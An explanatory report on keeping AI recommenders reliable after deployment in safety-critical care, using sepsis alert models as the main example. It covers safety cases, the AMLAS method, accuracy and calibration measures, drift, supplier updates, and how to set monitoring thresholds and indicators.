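# Continuous quality assurance of AI recommendations in safety-critical use

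## AI recommenders in safety-critical work and what a safety assessment covers

An AI recommender is an AI system that suggests an action, or produces a score or alert that prompts one, for a person to accept or reject. Some hospitals use recommenders to identify patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Researchers have built others that suggest drug doses. These uses are safety-critical because a wrong action can kill or injure someone. Responsibility falls on both the organisation that builds the recommender (the developer) and the organisation that uses it in its own work (the deployer). Continuous quality assurance is their work after launch to check whether the recommendations remain reliable and to correct them when they do not.

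Recommenders of this sort are now common in US hospitals. According to Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis model as of August 2025 (cited in Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

Quality assurance is comparatively easy for the recommenders most people know, which are those in shops and on video sites. A video site learns within seconds whether a viewer clicked, millions of times a day. A bad suggestion wastes a moment of the viewer's time, and the operator can show two versions of the software to different viewers and keep whichever draws more clicks. In a hospital, the nearest equivalent to a click is a doctor accepting a sepsis alert, which shows only that the doctor agreed. Confirming whether the patient really had sepsis may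 take days of laboratory work and a chart review. A false alert can lead to needless antibiotics, and a missed case can end in death, so a hospital can't experiment on patients as freely as a video site experiments on viewers.

### From patient data to outcome

One example is the AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London that suggests doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. The software takes 48 measurements from the patient's electronic record and produces a broad dose band for each treatment every four hours (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020, *Artificial intelligence in health care*).

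AI recommendations can be wrong because the input data are incomplete, inaccurate or late. Electronic records don't include the fluid patients lose through their skin and breath, so the software may suggest more fluid for a patient who a doctor at the bedside can see already has too much. A doctor might ignore a wildly abnormal blood result because it may come from a botched sample, but the software lacks the background knowledge to do this. Epic advises hospitals to disregard its sepsis model's scores in the first hour if no blood count is back yet. Across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases had already met the criteria for sepsis in that hour, so the model had no usable score for them.

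A safety assessment also covers the model's output. The AI Clinician uses only the patient's current state, so it can recommend an abrupt jump in vasopressor dose that departs from normal practice. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, treated such jumps as a major clinical danger and redesigned a similar model to reduce them.

Staff do not see most of what a model computes. Epic's software scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the threshold above which an alert appears. A threshold that works at one hospital may not work at another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare needed 37. Using Michigan's threshold at Emory would give staff too many alerts, while using Emory's at Michigan would miss cases. Staff can also miss an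 alert because nobody is watching the screen, or stop reading alerts because they appear too often.

A person then decides whether to follow the recommendation. Habli and colleagues point out that the recommender adds little if doctors work out their own answer every time, but that the human check is worth little if they accept its answer blindly. Jia and colleagues designed a workflow for trials that at least makes this problem visible. The doctor enters a dose, sees the recommendation, and then makes the final decision. Comparing the first and final doses shows how much the software changed the doctor's decision.

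Finally, the outcome depends on much besides the recommendation. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, describes a study of TREWS, a different sepsis alert, among 6,877 septic patients at five hospitals. Where staff confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. But the review also notes that the speed of response was not randomised, so patients who got a quick response may have differed in other ways. Outcomes alone are a poor guide to whether a recommendation was right, because a correct alert doesn't help if everyone ignores it, and some patients recover after a wrong one.

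### Hazards and safety cases

Safety engineers organise their work around hazards, which are situations that can lead to harm, such as a septic patient left untreated. A model error becomes a hazard only through a chain of events, and the length of that chain depends on the setting. A missed alert matters less on a ward where nurses screen every patient by hand than on one where they have stopped because the software does it.

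A safety assessment is the review in which a regulator, a deployer or an independent assessor decides whether a system is safe enough to use. It often centres on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In England, two National Health Service standards (DCB0129 and DCB0160) require a safety case for health IT systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. For a sepsis recommender, a claim might be that it catches at least 80% of cases on the wards that use it, and the evidence might be a test on last year's patients. The argument has to explain why results from those patients should hold for patients treated after launch, and it is usually the part that most needs scrutiny. Writing the argument down forces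 the developer to state assumptions that would otherwise go unrecorded.

### The six stages of AMLAS

For machine learning, a well-developed method of building a safety case is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published the first version, and Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, a peer-reviewed one. Despite the name, people have applied it to systems that only advise. It has six stages, which run alongside development:

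1. Safety assurance scoping. The team starts from the hazards of the whole system, people included, and works out which safety requirements the machine-learning component must meet. At this point the requirements do not mention machine learning at all.
2. Safety requirements. The team translates them into something measurable, such as a minimum share of septic patients flagged.
3. Data management. The team specifies and checks the data for training and testing. Do they match the place of use? Are the labels right? Do they cover the full range of patients?
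4. Model learning. Developers train the model, test it internally and record why they made the choices they did.
5. Model verification. The team tests the finished model on data that played no part in training, and sometimes adds mathematical proofs about its behaviour.
6. Model deployment. The team installs the model in the real system and shows that the safety requirements still hold there.

Each stage produces a written argument, and together these arguments make up the component's safety case. A failure at one stage sends the team back to an earlier one. The process involves considerable paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians, counts 34 separate items of safety evidence. AMLAS also assumes that the model learns from labelled examples before launch. The AI Clinician instead learned by reinforcement learning, in which software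 works out a strategy from rewards for good results. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to such systems, chiefly by replacing fixed datasets with plans for training, testing and verification.

The 2021 version of the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues covers operation after deployment only in stage six. It requires developers to monitor the model's outputs and to check throughout operation that the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. It also suggests ways to introduce the system more cautiously. In silent running, or shadow deployment, the recommender works on live data but users do not see its output. In a controlled trial, an eye-disease system might advise hospital doctors for six months while they remain free to overrule it. The deployment argument makes two claims, that the component meets its safety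 requirements once installed and that it continues to meet them in operation. The guidance explains how to design a system that tolerates predictable errors, but it refers the reader to separate guidance for showing that the observed behaviour stays safe.

Paterson and colleagues (2025) go further and describe two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring compares performance with the safety requirements while the system runs, and triggers a fallback if performance drops too low. Offline monitoring looks for changes around the system that make the requirements out of date. Their example is a recommender for prostate cancer diagnosis. In use, it turned out that the software could correctly report cancer in a sample but mark too little of the affected tissue. Nobody had listed this hazardous condition at the design stage, so the team had to reopen its hazard analysis. Paterson and colleagues still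 count the development of through-life monitoring among their open questions. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, but left deployment testing in the field for later.

### Acceptance testing, quality control and quality assurance

In *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024) apply to AI three terms that hospitals took from the physicists who look after scanners. Acceptance testing means trying a newly installed tool on the hospital's own patients' data before deciding whether to use it. Quality control means routine checks while the tool is in use. Quality assurance is the whole system, including both of these, user training, and clear responsibility for acting on a bad result.

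Their programme has four steps. The hospital runs acceptance tests, sets a performance baseline, monitors for departures from it, and revalidates the tool whenever a workflow change might affect its output. Riskier tools need more frequent checks. The developer should supply a reference dataset and state how far results may deviate before someone investigates.

The proposed model is mammography. US law requires breast-screening centres to test new equipment, keep testing it, train their staff and compare their readings with biopsy results every year. The biopsy comparison matters most for a recommender. Rerunning a fixed reference dataset each month will reveal changes to the software, but if the software is unchanged, the result will be the same even if the patients on the ward have changed. Only fresh cases with known answers can reveal a change in the patients.

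Specialists have proposed all this, but practice lags behind. Mahmood and colleagues wrote their paper because no standard protocol existed, and Wong and colleagues observe that health systems commonly switch on sepsis prediction tools without first validating them locally. Local validation is part of acceptance testing, which is the easiest of these jobs.

### A worked example

To illustrate the basic measures, suppose a hospital's sepsis recommender scores 2,000 patients a month. Of these patients, 100 have sepsis, and the recommender raises an alert for 200.

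| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| No alert | 20 | 1,780 | 1,800 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the recommender flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The other 20 septic patients are among the 1,800 it did not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 80 out of 200, or 40%. Plain accuracy, the share of all patients sorted correctly, is misleading here because this recommender scores 93%, while one that never raised an alert would score 95% and miss every case.

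The invented hospital does rather well compared with published results for sepsis alerts. Wong and colleagues found that Epic's current model had positive predictive values between 13% and 26% when thresholds were set to catch 60% of cases. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% for the first version among admitted patients. It also cites positive predictive values from 5.8% to 54% for sepsis alerts in emergency departments generally.

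Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is, so part of such a spread is unrelated to the quality of the software. If only 50 of the 2,000 patients had sepsis, and the recommender flagged the same proportions of patients with and without sepsis as before, it would raise about 40 correct alerts and 123 false ones. Positive predictive value would drop from 40% to about 25% without any change in the model.

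Positive predictive value also depends on whether one counts patients or predictions, so a figure given without its unit of counting is close to useless. The table counts each patient once, but a model that recalculates its score all day makes many predictions per patient. For the second version of Epic's sepsis model, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reported 14.5% per hospital stay but roughly 4% per prediction, or about 24 false alerts for every true one.

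Filling in the table requires ground truth, the best available record of the right answers. For the top row, someone can review the charts of the 200 flagged patients. The bottom row is much harder because the 20 missed cases look like the other unflagged patients until someone checks their records. An older evaluation, *Automated electronic medical record sepsis detection in the emergency department*, had this problem. Reviewers checked the records of all 795 patients with alerts and confirmed sepsis in 355, a positive predictive value of 44.7%. They checked only a sample of the patients without alerts, so they could not calculate sensitivity.

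Ground truth is also a convention. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic if an organ-failure score worsened by at least two points around the time of a suspected infection. An infection counted as suspected only if clinicians had ordered a laboratory culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. A septic patient whose infection nobody suspected would therefore be counted as not septic, and the recommender's failure to raise an alert would be scored as correct.

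Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose the invented recommender attaches a probability of sepsis to each of its 200 alerts, and these average 40%. About 80 of those patients should have sepsis, and 80 do. If the probabilities averaged 70%, they would imply 140 cases and the recommender would be overconfident, although its sensitivity and positive predictive value would not change. A doctor who sees a 70% probability may start a treatment that a 40% probability would not have justified.

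Two kinds of change over time can make these numbers inaccurate. Input drift is a change in the data the recommender receives. For example, the laboratory might buy a new analyser that reads slightly high, or the hospital might open a cancer ward, so that its patients are sicker on average. Input drift can be harmless if the model works well on the new data. Concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to the right answer. For example, a new virus might cause the fever and racing heart that used to point to sepsis in patients who do not have sepsis. Concept drift can make recommendations less accurate even when the incoming data look much the same as before.

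### Why most of the evidence is medical

Medicine supplies most of the published evidence on how recommenders perform in use, probably because hospitals run them in large numbers and electronic records hold both the inputs and a later diagnosis that researchers can compare with the alert. Other safety-critical industries have moved more slowly. Habli and colleagues attribute some of the reluctance in aviation and nuclear power to the difficulty of assuring AI and of establishing who is accountable for its mistakes. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the European aviation regulator's first usable guidance on machine learning covered only systems that assist a human. In cars, machine learning often feeds directly into braking or steering, so there is no recommendation for a person to assess. The same safety reasoning still applies outside medicine. Paterson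 and colleagues describe a wildfire alert system whose safety case focuses on two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one. These correspond to the 20 and the 120 in the sepsis table.

### What a one-time assessment leaves open

Safety cases developed in fields such as aviation, rail and nuclear power. In those fields, Lee and colleagues explain, engineers validate a system against fixed requirements, and the safety case then largely holds until the next design change. There is less reason to expect this of a recommender. If it relies on a model from an outside supplier, the supplier may update the model without telling the deployer. Habli and colleagues warn that a recommender can also change how staff work, and the assumptions in the safety case may then no longer be true.

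Engineers call the alternative continuous safety assurance. According to *CUBICS* (2026), it aims to keep the safety argument valid throughout a system's life by monitoring the system in operation, finding where the argument has weakened and updating it. The paper adds that such monitors typically report only whether the system has broken a limit, and do not quantify how likely failure has become.

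Suppose an assessor approves the invented hospital's recommender because this month's table shows a sensitivity of 80% and a positive predictive value of 40%. How will the hospital know whether those figures still hold next year?

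## How recommendations deteriorate after deployment

Suppose the hospital in the invented example fills in its table again next year and finds that sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 60%. The recommender may have become worse. But if the 80% came from the developer's tests at other hospitals, the recommender may never have caught 80% of cases at this one. Or the hospital may have adopted a new definition of sepsis, so that the second table counts different patients as cases. These explanations need different responses. If the hospital retrains its model because the definition changed, it will spend months repairing software that works as well as before.

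Studies of sepsis models usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1. Unlike sensitivity, AUROC does not depend on where the hospital sets its alert threshold.

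### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It flagged 183 of the patients with sepsis (7%) whom staff had not given timely antibiotics, the group an alert could have helped most.

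The study compared Michigan's result of 0.63 with the developer's figure of 0.76 or more and had no earlier figure from Michigan, so the gap does not show that the model deteriorated. Part of the gap came from differences in measurement. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the company had in essence built a model to predict the sepsis clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. His team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. By that stricter test, the model performed poorly at Michigan throughout the study period, which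 began in December 2018, soon after the model's release.

The second version, released in 2022, lets each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems. The second version did better at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. The second version's lowest result was at Michigan, where 39% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and its highest was at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where 60% did. The researchers think the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital. They collected the data immediately after each site switched over, so the differences reflect how well the model suited each hospital at launch and don't show whether its performance lasts.

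The second version's figures can also vary widely with the method of measurement. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested one set of scores from 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern US, against three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one common in research and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance. The unit of counting made a larger difference. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the AUROC was 0.86 when researchers counted each hospital stay once and 0.62 when they counted every prediction. A hospital that switched from the first method to the second between annual reviews would record a large drop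 even if the model performed as well as before. It can avoid this mistake by recalculating last year's AUROC with this year's method.

### Different patients and different users

In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many sepsis alerts, and in April 2020 the hospital paused them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports the number of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in four health systems, including Michigan's. The model flagged 9% of patients a day (953 of 10,159) three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after it.

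Some of that rise occurred because the hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, so many of the healthier patients were gone. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share from 9% to about 14%. The rest of the rise came from extra alerts, whose daily number rose by 43%. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and the extra alerts may have been correct, since many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill. The study documents a jump in workload, which was reason enough for Michigan to stop the alerts.

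Users can change as well. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring platform on two commercial tools that report findings on chest X-rays. At each of two National Health Service (NHS) trusts, four readers accepted or rejected the tools' output in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed level at one trust and rose at the other. The researchers suspect growing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. If they are right, readers would accept more of the tools' mistakes even if the tools made no more of them than before.

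### New equipment and new codes

Software that reads medical images learns from images processed by a particular set of machines. Another manufacturer's machine, or the same machine with new settings, can make the same breast look different. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) set out to count such differences across the UK. They used images of a phantom, a standard test object that screening centres already X-ray for routine quality control. Because the object stays the same, a difference between two images must come from the machine or its settings.

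A model can need adjusting even after a large and successful test. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes Google's mammography system, which detected 54.1% of cancers on 115,973 stored mammograms from five NHS screening services, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The system then ran on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without affecting care. The new data differed enough from the stored set that the threshold needed recalibrating. Different equipment or a different mix of women could cause such a mismatch.

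Codes cause a similar problem in recommenders that read patient records. A route code records how a drug enters the body, such as by mouth, by injection or as an eye drop. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which route codes caused alerts to appear wrongly or fail to appear. One common fault was a code list that included routes by which a drug does not reach the whole body, so software could treat an antibiotic eye drop as if it were an antibiotic injection. The cases concern decision-support software generally, but a machine-learning model that takes "on antibiotics" as an input depends on the same lists. If a hospital adds or renames a code, that input can change suddenly even when the patients have not changed.

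### Changed practice

The right answer also changes as medical practice changes. Pathologists, for example, keep revising their definitions for grading and staging tumours, and Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Time for Pathology AI* that algorithms have to keep up. A model trained on the old grades will still reproduce them accurately after pathologists have abandoned them, which is a form of concept drift.

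Wong, Cao and colleagues note that many hospitals built their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an alert could therefore correctly identify a dangerously ill patient and still trigger steps that did not suit a viral disease.

A new treatment guideline and a new reporting definition can lower a recommender's measured score by the same amount, but they matter differently to patients. A recommender that follows an old guideline gives worse advice than before if doctors should now treat a group of patients differently, but its advice remains just as useful if a health agency only changes which cases it counts. This distinction matters in practice for sepsis because a revised US surveillance definition was under consideration when Dutta and colleagues published their study.

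The recommender can itself change clinical practice. Because the research definition of sepsis depends partly on clinicians ordering cultures and antibiotics, an alert that prompts those orders can cause a patient to meet the definition, and the alert is then counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model was introduced, which makes substantial inflation less likely.

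### Broken data feeds

A recommender can keep producing scores after part of its data has stopped arriving. The version of Epic's model that Dutta and colleagues tested treated a blank entry for oxygen delivery as room air. This default is sensible when records are arriving normally, because most patients without an entry probably need no extra oxygen. But if the connection to the oxygen records failed, the model would treat a patient on high-flow oxygen as breathing room air. The patient's score would probably drop, with nothing on the screen to show why.

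Late data can do similar damage. Epic advises disregarding early scores until a blood count is back, so a slower laboratory leaves more patients without a usable score. This would happen without any change to the software, and its accuracy among the patients it did score might also appear unchanged.

Sometimes the model's scores are missing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* excluded 82 hospital stays because more than two hours of predictions were missing after admission, and five more because of later gaps. These exclusions were few compared with the 31,951 stays it kept, but they mean the published accuracy describes the model only while it was running. A hospital also needs to know how often the model is down, because patients with sepsis get no alerts from it during that time.

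### Updates from a supplier

An update can greatly improve a recommender and still cause problems at individual hospitals. Epic's second version was much better than its first, but the same score means something different in each. Researchers evaluating the first version used an alert threshold of 6. With the second, a threshold of 9 would have flagged 21.2% of visits at Mass General Brigham, and Epic suggested 25 as a starting point for evaluation. A hospital that installed the better model but kept its threshold at 6 could therefore have overwhelmed its staff with alerts.

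Models with the same version number can also differ slightly when each hospital tunes its copy on its own patients' data. A good result at one hospital is then weaker evidence about how the model performs at another. Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026) warn in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* that these local variants make it harder to trace which model produced a result and who is accountable for it.

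Retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses something it learned earlier while learning from new data. Al-Horani and Tadesse give the example of an imaging model that stops recognising rare tumours. If those tumours make up one case in a thousand, the model's overall accuracy could rise after the update even though it now misses all of them. A deployer would have to test the rare cases separately to detect the loss.

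### Recommenders built on language models

A large language model can give different answers to the same question. A conventional sepsis model given the same measurements twice will normally return the same score. A language model produces its answer piece by piece, usually with some random choice among likely continuations, so it may recommend one dose now and another a minute later. Turning the randomness down reduces the variation but does not always remove it, because small differences in how the supplier's computers carry out the calculation can change which word the model chooses, and everything after that word may then differ.

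This variation makes deterioration harder to detect. Suppose a developer has 100 test cases and the recommender has a 90% chance of answering each one correctly. Its score on a single run will usually fall between 84 and 96. If the supplier then changes the model and the chance drops to 85%, a single run will still score 84 or more about two times in three, and the developer will see nothing unusual. Asking each question ten times narrows the normal range to roughly 88% to 92%, so a drop to 85% would almost always stand out. But repetition only improves the measurement on those 100 cases and cannot show how the recommender handles patients unlike them.

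The other difficulty is that the developer often does not control the model. Many developers send each question over the internet to a model on a supplier's computers. The supplier can replace that model, or change its filters or built-in instructions, while the developer's own software stays as it was at the safety assessment. If the service keeps the same name, the developer's change log will have no entry for the change. Some suppliers offer dated versions that they promise not to alter, which helps as long as those versions remain available.

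A hospital's recommender may depend on a language model even if the hospital doesn't think of it as one. Dutta and colleagues describe newer sepsis models that use language models to pick out clues from doctors' and nurses' notes, such as a suspected infection or confusion in the patient. If a new release of the language model classified "rule out infection" as a suspected infection where the old one had not, the sepsis scores would shift, but an engineer who inspected only the sepsis model would find no change.

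### How often models deteriorate

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, found degradation over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. They trained four common types of model, from linear regression to a neural network, on each of 32 datasets. The datasets covered flight delays at 15 US airports, 11 share prices, waiting times at four hospital outpatient facilities, and temperature and humidity in Basel.

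The test imitated a launch on a random date. A model learned from one year of data and then made predictions for a later period, without any retraining in between. The researchers calculated its mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between its predictions and the true values, and divided the later error by the error at the time of training:

relative error = mean squared error at the later date ÷ mean squared error at training

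A result of 1 means the squared error has not changed, and 2 means it has doubled. They repeated this for 20,000 simulated launches and plotted the results against time since training.

These results don't show what share of deployed tools will fail, and the 91% figure could be too high or too low for medical recommenders. The 128 combinations are not a sample of tools in use, and none of them recommended a treatment. Even the hospital models only predicted waiting times. The paper gives no numerical cut-off for calling a combination degraded, so the 91% may include increases in error too small to change anybody's decision. But Vela and colleagues chose data without abrupt changes, and data in a real hospital can change abruptly, which could make the figure too low.

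Vela and colleagues found that some models stayed accurate for several years. On one dataset, a neural network predicted well for a year and then failed, while a linear regression trained on the same data stayed accurate. A fixed model's average error would stay the same if new cases came from exactly the same process as the old ones, so Vela and colleagues go too far in concluding that this "aging" is separate from drift in the data. A more cautious reading is that some models tolerate small changes that make others fail. The study also found errors that rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, even in data with no visible seasonal pattern, so comparing January with July could make a seasonal swing look like deterioration.

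Evidence from deployed medical systems is more limited and more mixed. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation, and none of them kept the performance it had shown at validation. Calibration consistently drifted, often before other changes became detectable. Calibration can drift first because some errors in a model's probabilities don't affect its AUROC. If the probabilities all become twice as high as they should be, the patients remain in the same order of risk, so the AUROC doesn't change. A study of four systems in one organisation can't establish how common this deterioration is elsewhere.

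Dutta and colleagues detected no such decline in discrimination when they calculated the weekly AUROC of the second version of Epic's model from mid-March to the end of August 2024. The model ran silently, so its alerts could not influence staff, and nobody changed its version or settings. These conditions favour stable performance, and the period was under six months and included no winter.

The two chest X-ray tools that Luis and colleagues monitored also looked mostly stable, although this was a simulation on stored images, with no supplier updates during it. The results come from only one of the two trusts, because the platform kept raw data for 30 days and the researchers extracted the other trust's data too late. They used charts designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that a tool would report a given finding, so they could have missed a smaller shift. They also tracked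 how often each tool reported a finding without checking whether it was right, so a tool could have become less accurate while still reporting findings at the same rate.

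## Deciding what to measure and record

The invented hospital cannot measure safety directly, so it has to choose a number it can calculate from its records and decide how far that number may fall before the recommender is no longer safe enough to use. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), explains in a non-binding guide to monitoring AI systems after launch that a measurement becomes an indicator only when someone has stated its acceptable range and what it means to be outside it. For example, a blood sugar reading of 115 mg/dL means little to someone who doesn't know that the acceptable range is 70 to 99 and that a higher reading calls for a closer look at the patient.

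AESIA advises developers to choose indicators from their risk assessment. For the sepsis recommender, the main hazard is that the software does not flag a septic patient in time.

### From hazard to limit

The hospital can get from this hazard to a limit in four steps. The figures are again invented.

1. Set the time. The hospital's doctors want every septic patient to have antibiotics within three hours of meeting the criteria for sepsis. Staff need about an hour after an alert to examine the patient and give the drug, so the alert has to appear within two hours. The indicator is therefore sensitivity within two hours. The recommender flags 80 of the month's 100 septic patients, but 4 of those alerts come too late, so the indicator stands at 76%.
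2. Set the tolerable harm. Before the hospital installed the recommender, 25 of every 100 septic patients got antibiotics late. The safety case claims that the number is now no higher than 20.
3. Estimate what staff do. When an alert comes in time, staff treat 90% of the patients in time. They notice half of the other septic patients unaided and treat them in time too.
4. Solve for the limit. If s is sensitivity within two hours, the share of septic patients who get antibiotics late is 0.10 × s + 0.50 × (1 − s). This share is 0.20 or less as long as s is at least 0.75.

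The limit is 75%, and the recommender passes by one percentage point. The three-hour target and the figure of 20 late patients are judgements that should be made by clinicians and whoever accepts the risk on the hospital's behalf, not by the engineer who builds the monitor. The hospital could measure the two staff figures, but at this stage it may have only rough estimates, and small errors in them change the limit a lot.

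| Change to the assumptions | Lowest acceptable sensitivity within two hours |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| The safety case claims only that care is no worse than before (25 late) | 62.5% |
| Staff notice 30% of the other septic patients in time, not 50% | 83% |
| Staff treat 80% of flagged patients in time, not 90% | 100% |

In the last row, even a recommender that never missed a case would only just meet the target.

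The claim in the "no worse than before" row is common for AI systems. Lee and colleagues point out that the human or automated systems used as baselines were often never formally certified. If a hospital with a poor record on sepsis used that record as its baseline, it would set itself a limit that is easy to meet.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes a similar method in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). The developer lists the ways a component can fail, chooses metrics that capture each failure, converts them into a probability of failure and derives safety requirements from the result. EASA also asks for a margin, because a model may do worse on new data than on the data used to develop it. The agency concedes that connecting probabilities from machine learning with safety analysis is difficult and needs further investigation.

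Thresholds also need a margin for chance variation. If the recommender's true sensitivity is 76% and the hospital sees 100 septic patients a month, the monthly figure will fall below 75% by chance more than one month in three. Pooling six months of data narrows the usual range to roughly 73% to 79%, but delays warnings. This is why EASA wants developers to set an evaluation period along with each metric, target value and threshold. Control charts are a more systematic way to manage this trade-off.

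### Safety performance indicators

Engineers working on self-driving vehicles have developed the link between measurements and safety cases further. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles that the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, calls for safety performance indicators. Each is a metric with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds, and the developer has to fix the vehicle or the argument.

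Suppose a developer claims that its cars pass within 1.5 metres of a cyclist no more than once in every 10,000 passes. If the fleet's records show five such passes in 10,000, the claim has failed, even if nobody was hurt. A poor result on an ordinary performance measure, such as average journey time, would not disprove a claim in the safety case.

For the sepsis recommender, the 75% limit supports the claim about late treatment. The two staff figures in step 3 are also claims, and each needs its own indicator. Suppose the hospital monitors only the software, and staff responses gradually slow until they treat 80% of flagged patients in time instead of 90%. Sensitivity would stay at 76%, but 27 of every 100 septic patients would get antibiotics late, which is more than before the hospital had a recommender.

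Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, while leading indicators are meant to give warning before it does. Deaths from sepsis, a lagging indicator, are a poor way to detect a failing recommender. Suppose 15 of the hospital's 100 septic patients die in a normal month, and the share flagged in time falls from 76% to 60%. About six more patients a month then get late treatment. If late treatment raises their risk of death by ten percentage points, the fault adds less than one death a month, while chance alone can move the monthly total between about 8 and 22.

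Possible leading indicators include the share of patients with no blood count, the share of alerts that nobody opens, and the number of patients the software missed but staff caught in time. EASA likewise asks for data on near misses and on downward trends that could erode the safety margin. AESIA's suggestions begin with simple operating figures such as predictions per minute. These need a lower limit as well as an upper one, since a recommender that has stopped working produces no errors to count.

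AESIA also recommends keeping a history of test results. In its example, successive accuracy results of 99.8%, 99.6% and 99.2% are all above the 98% minimum but suggest a decline. Three results would come out in descending order by chance one time in six, so the pattern is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove there is a fault.

A leading indicator is useful only if it precedes harm. Before relying on the share of unopened alerts, the hospital should check its own records for whether patients with unopened alerts are treated later than patients whose alerts were opened. There may be no delay if nurses are phoning each other about the alerts instead of opening them.

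### What an average can hide

Suppose 10 of the month's 100 septic patients are on chemotherapy, which can suppress the rise in white blood cells that often points to infection. The recommender flags 2 of these 10 in time and 74 of the other 90. Overall sensitivity is still 76%, above the limit, but sensitivity for the chemotherapy patients is only 20%.

EASA warns that estimates of a model's error are averages, and asks developers to find the conditions in which errors are highest and respond, for example by limiting the system's use or changing the design around it. The hospital could tell nurses to keep screening chemotherapy patients by hand.

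Ten patients a month are too few for a reliable monthly figure, and checking many small groups makes false signals likely. If the hospital checks 20 independent subgroups with a test that gives a false signal 5% of the time, it has a 64% chance of at least one false signal. It is better to use the hazard analysis to choose a few subgroups in advance, such as patients whose illness or treatment changes the measurements the model relies on.

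Errors also differ in how dangerous they are. A recommender that misses 24 patients with mild sepsis has the same sensitivity as one that misses 24 patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure has fallen dangerously low. Setting a separate, stricter limit on missed cases of septic shock would distinguish the two.

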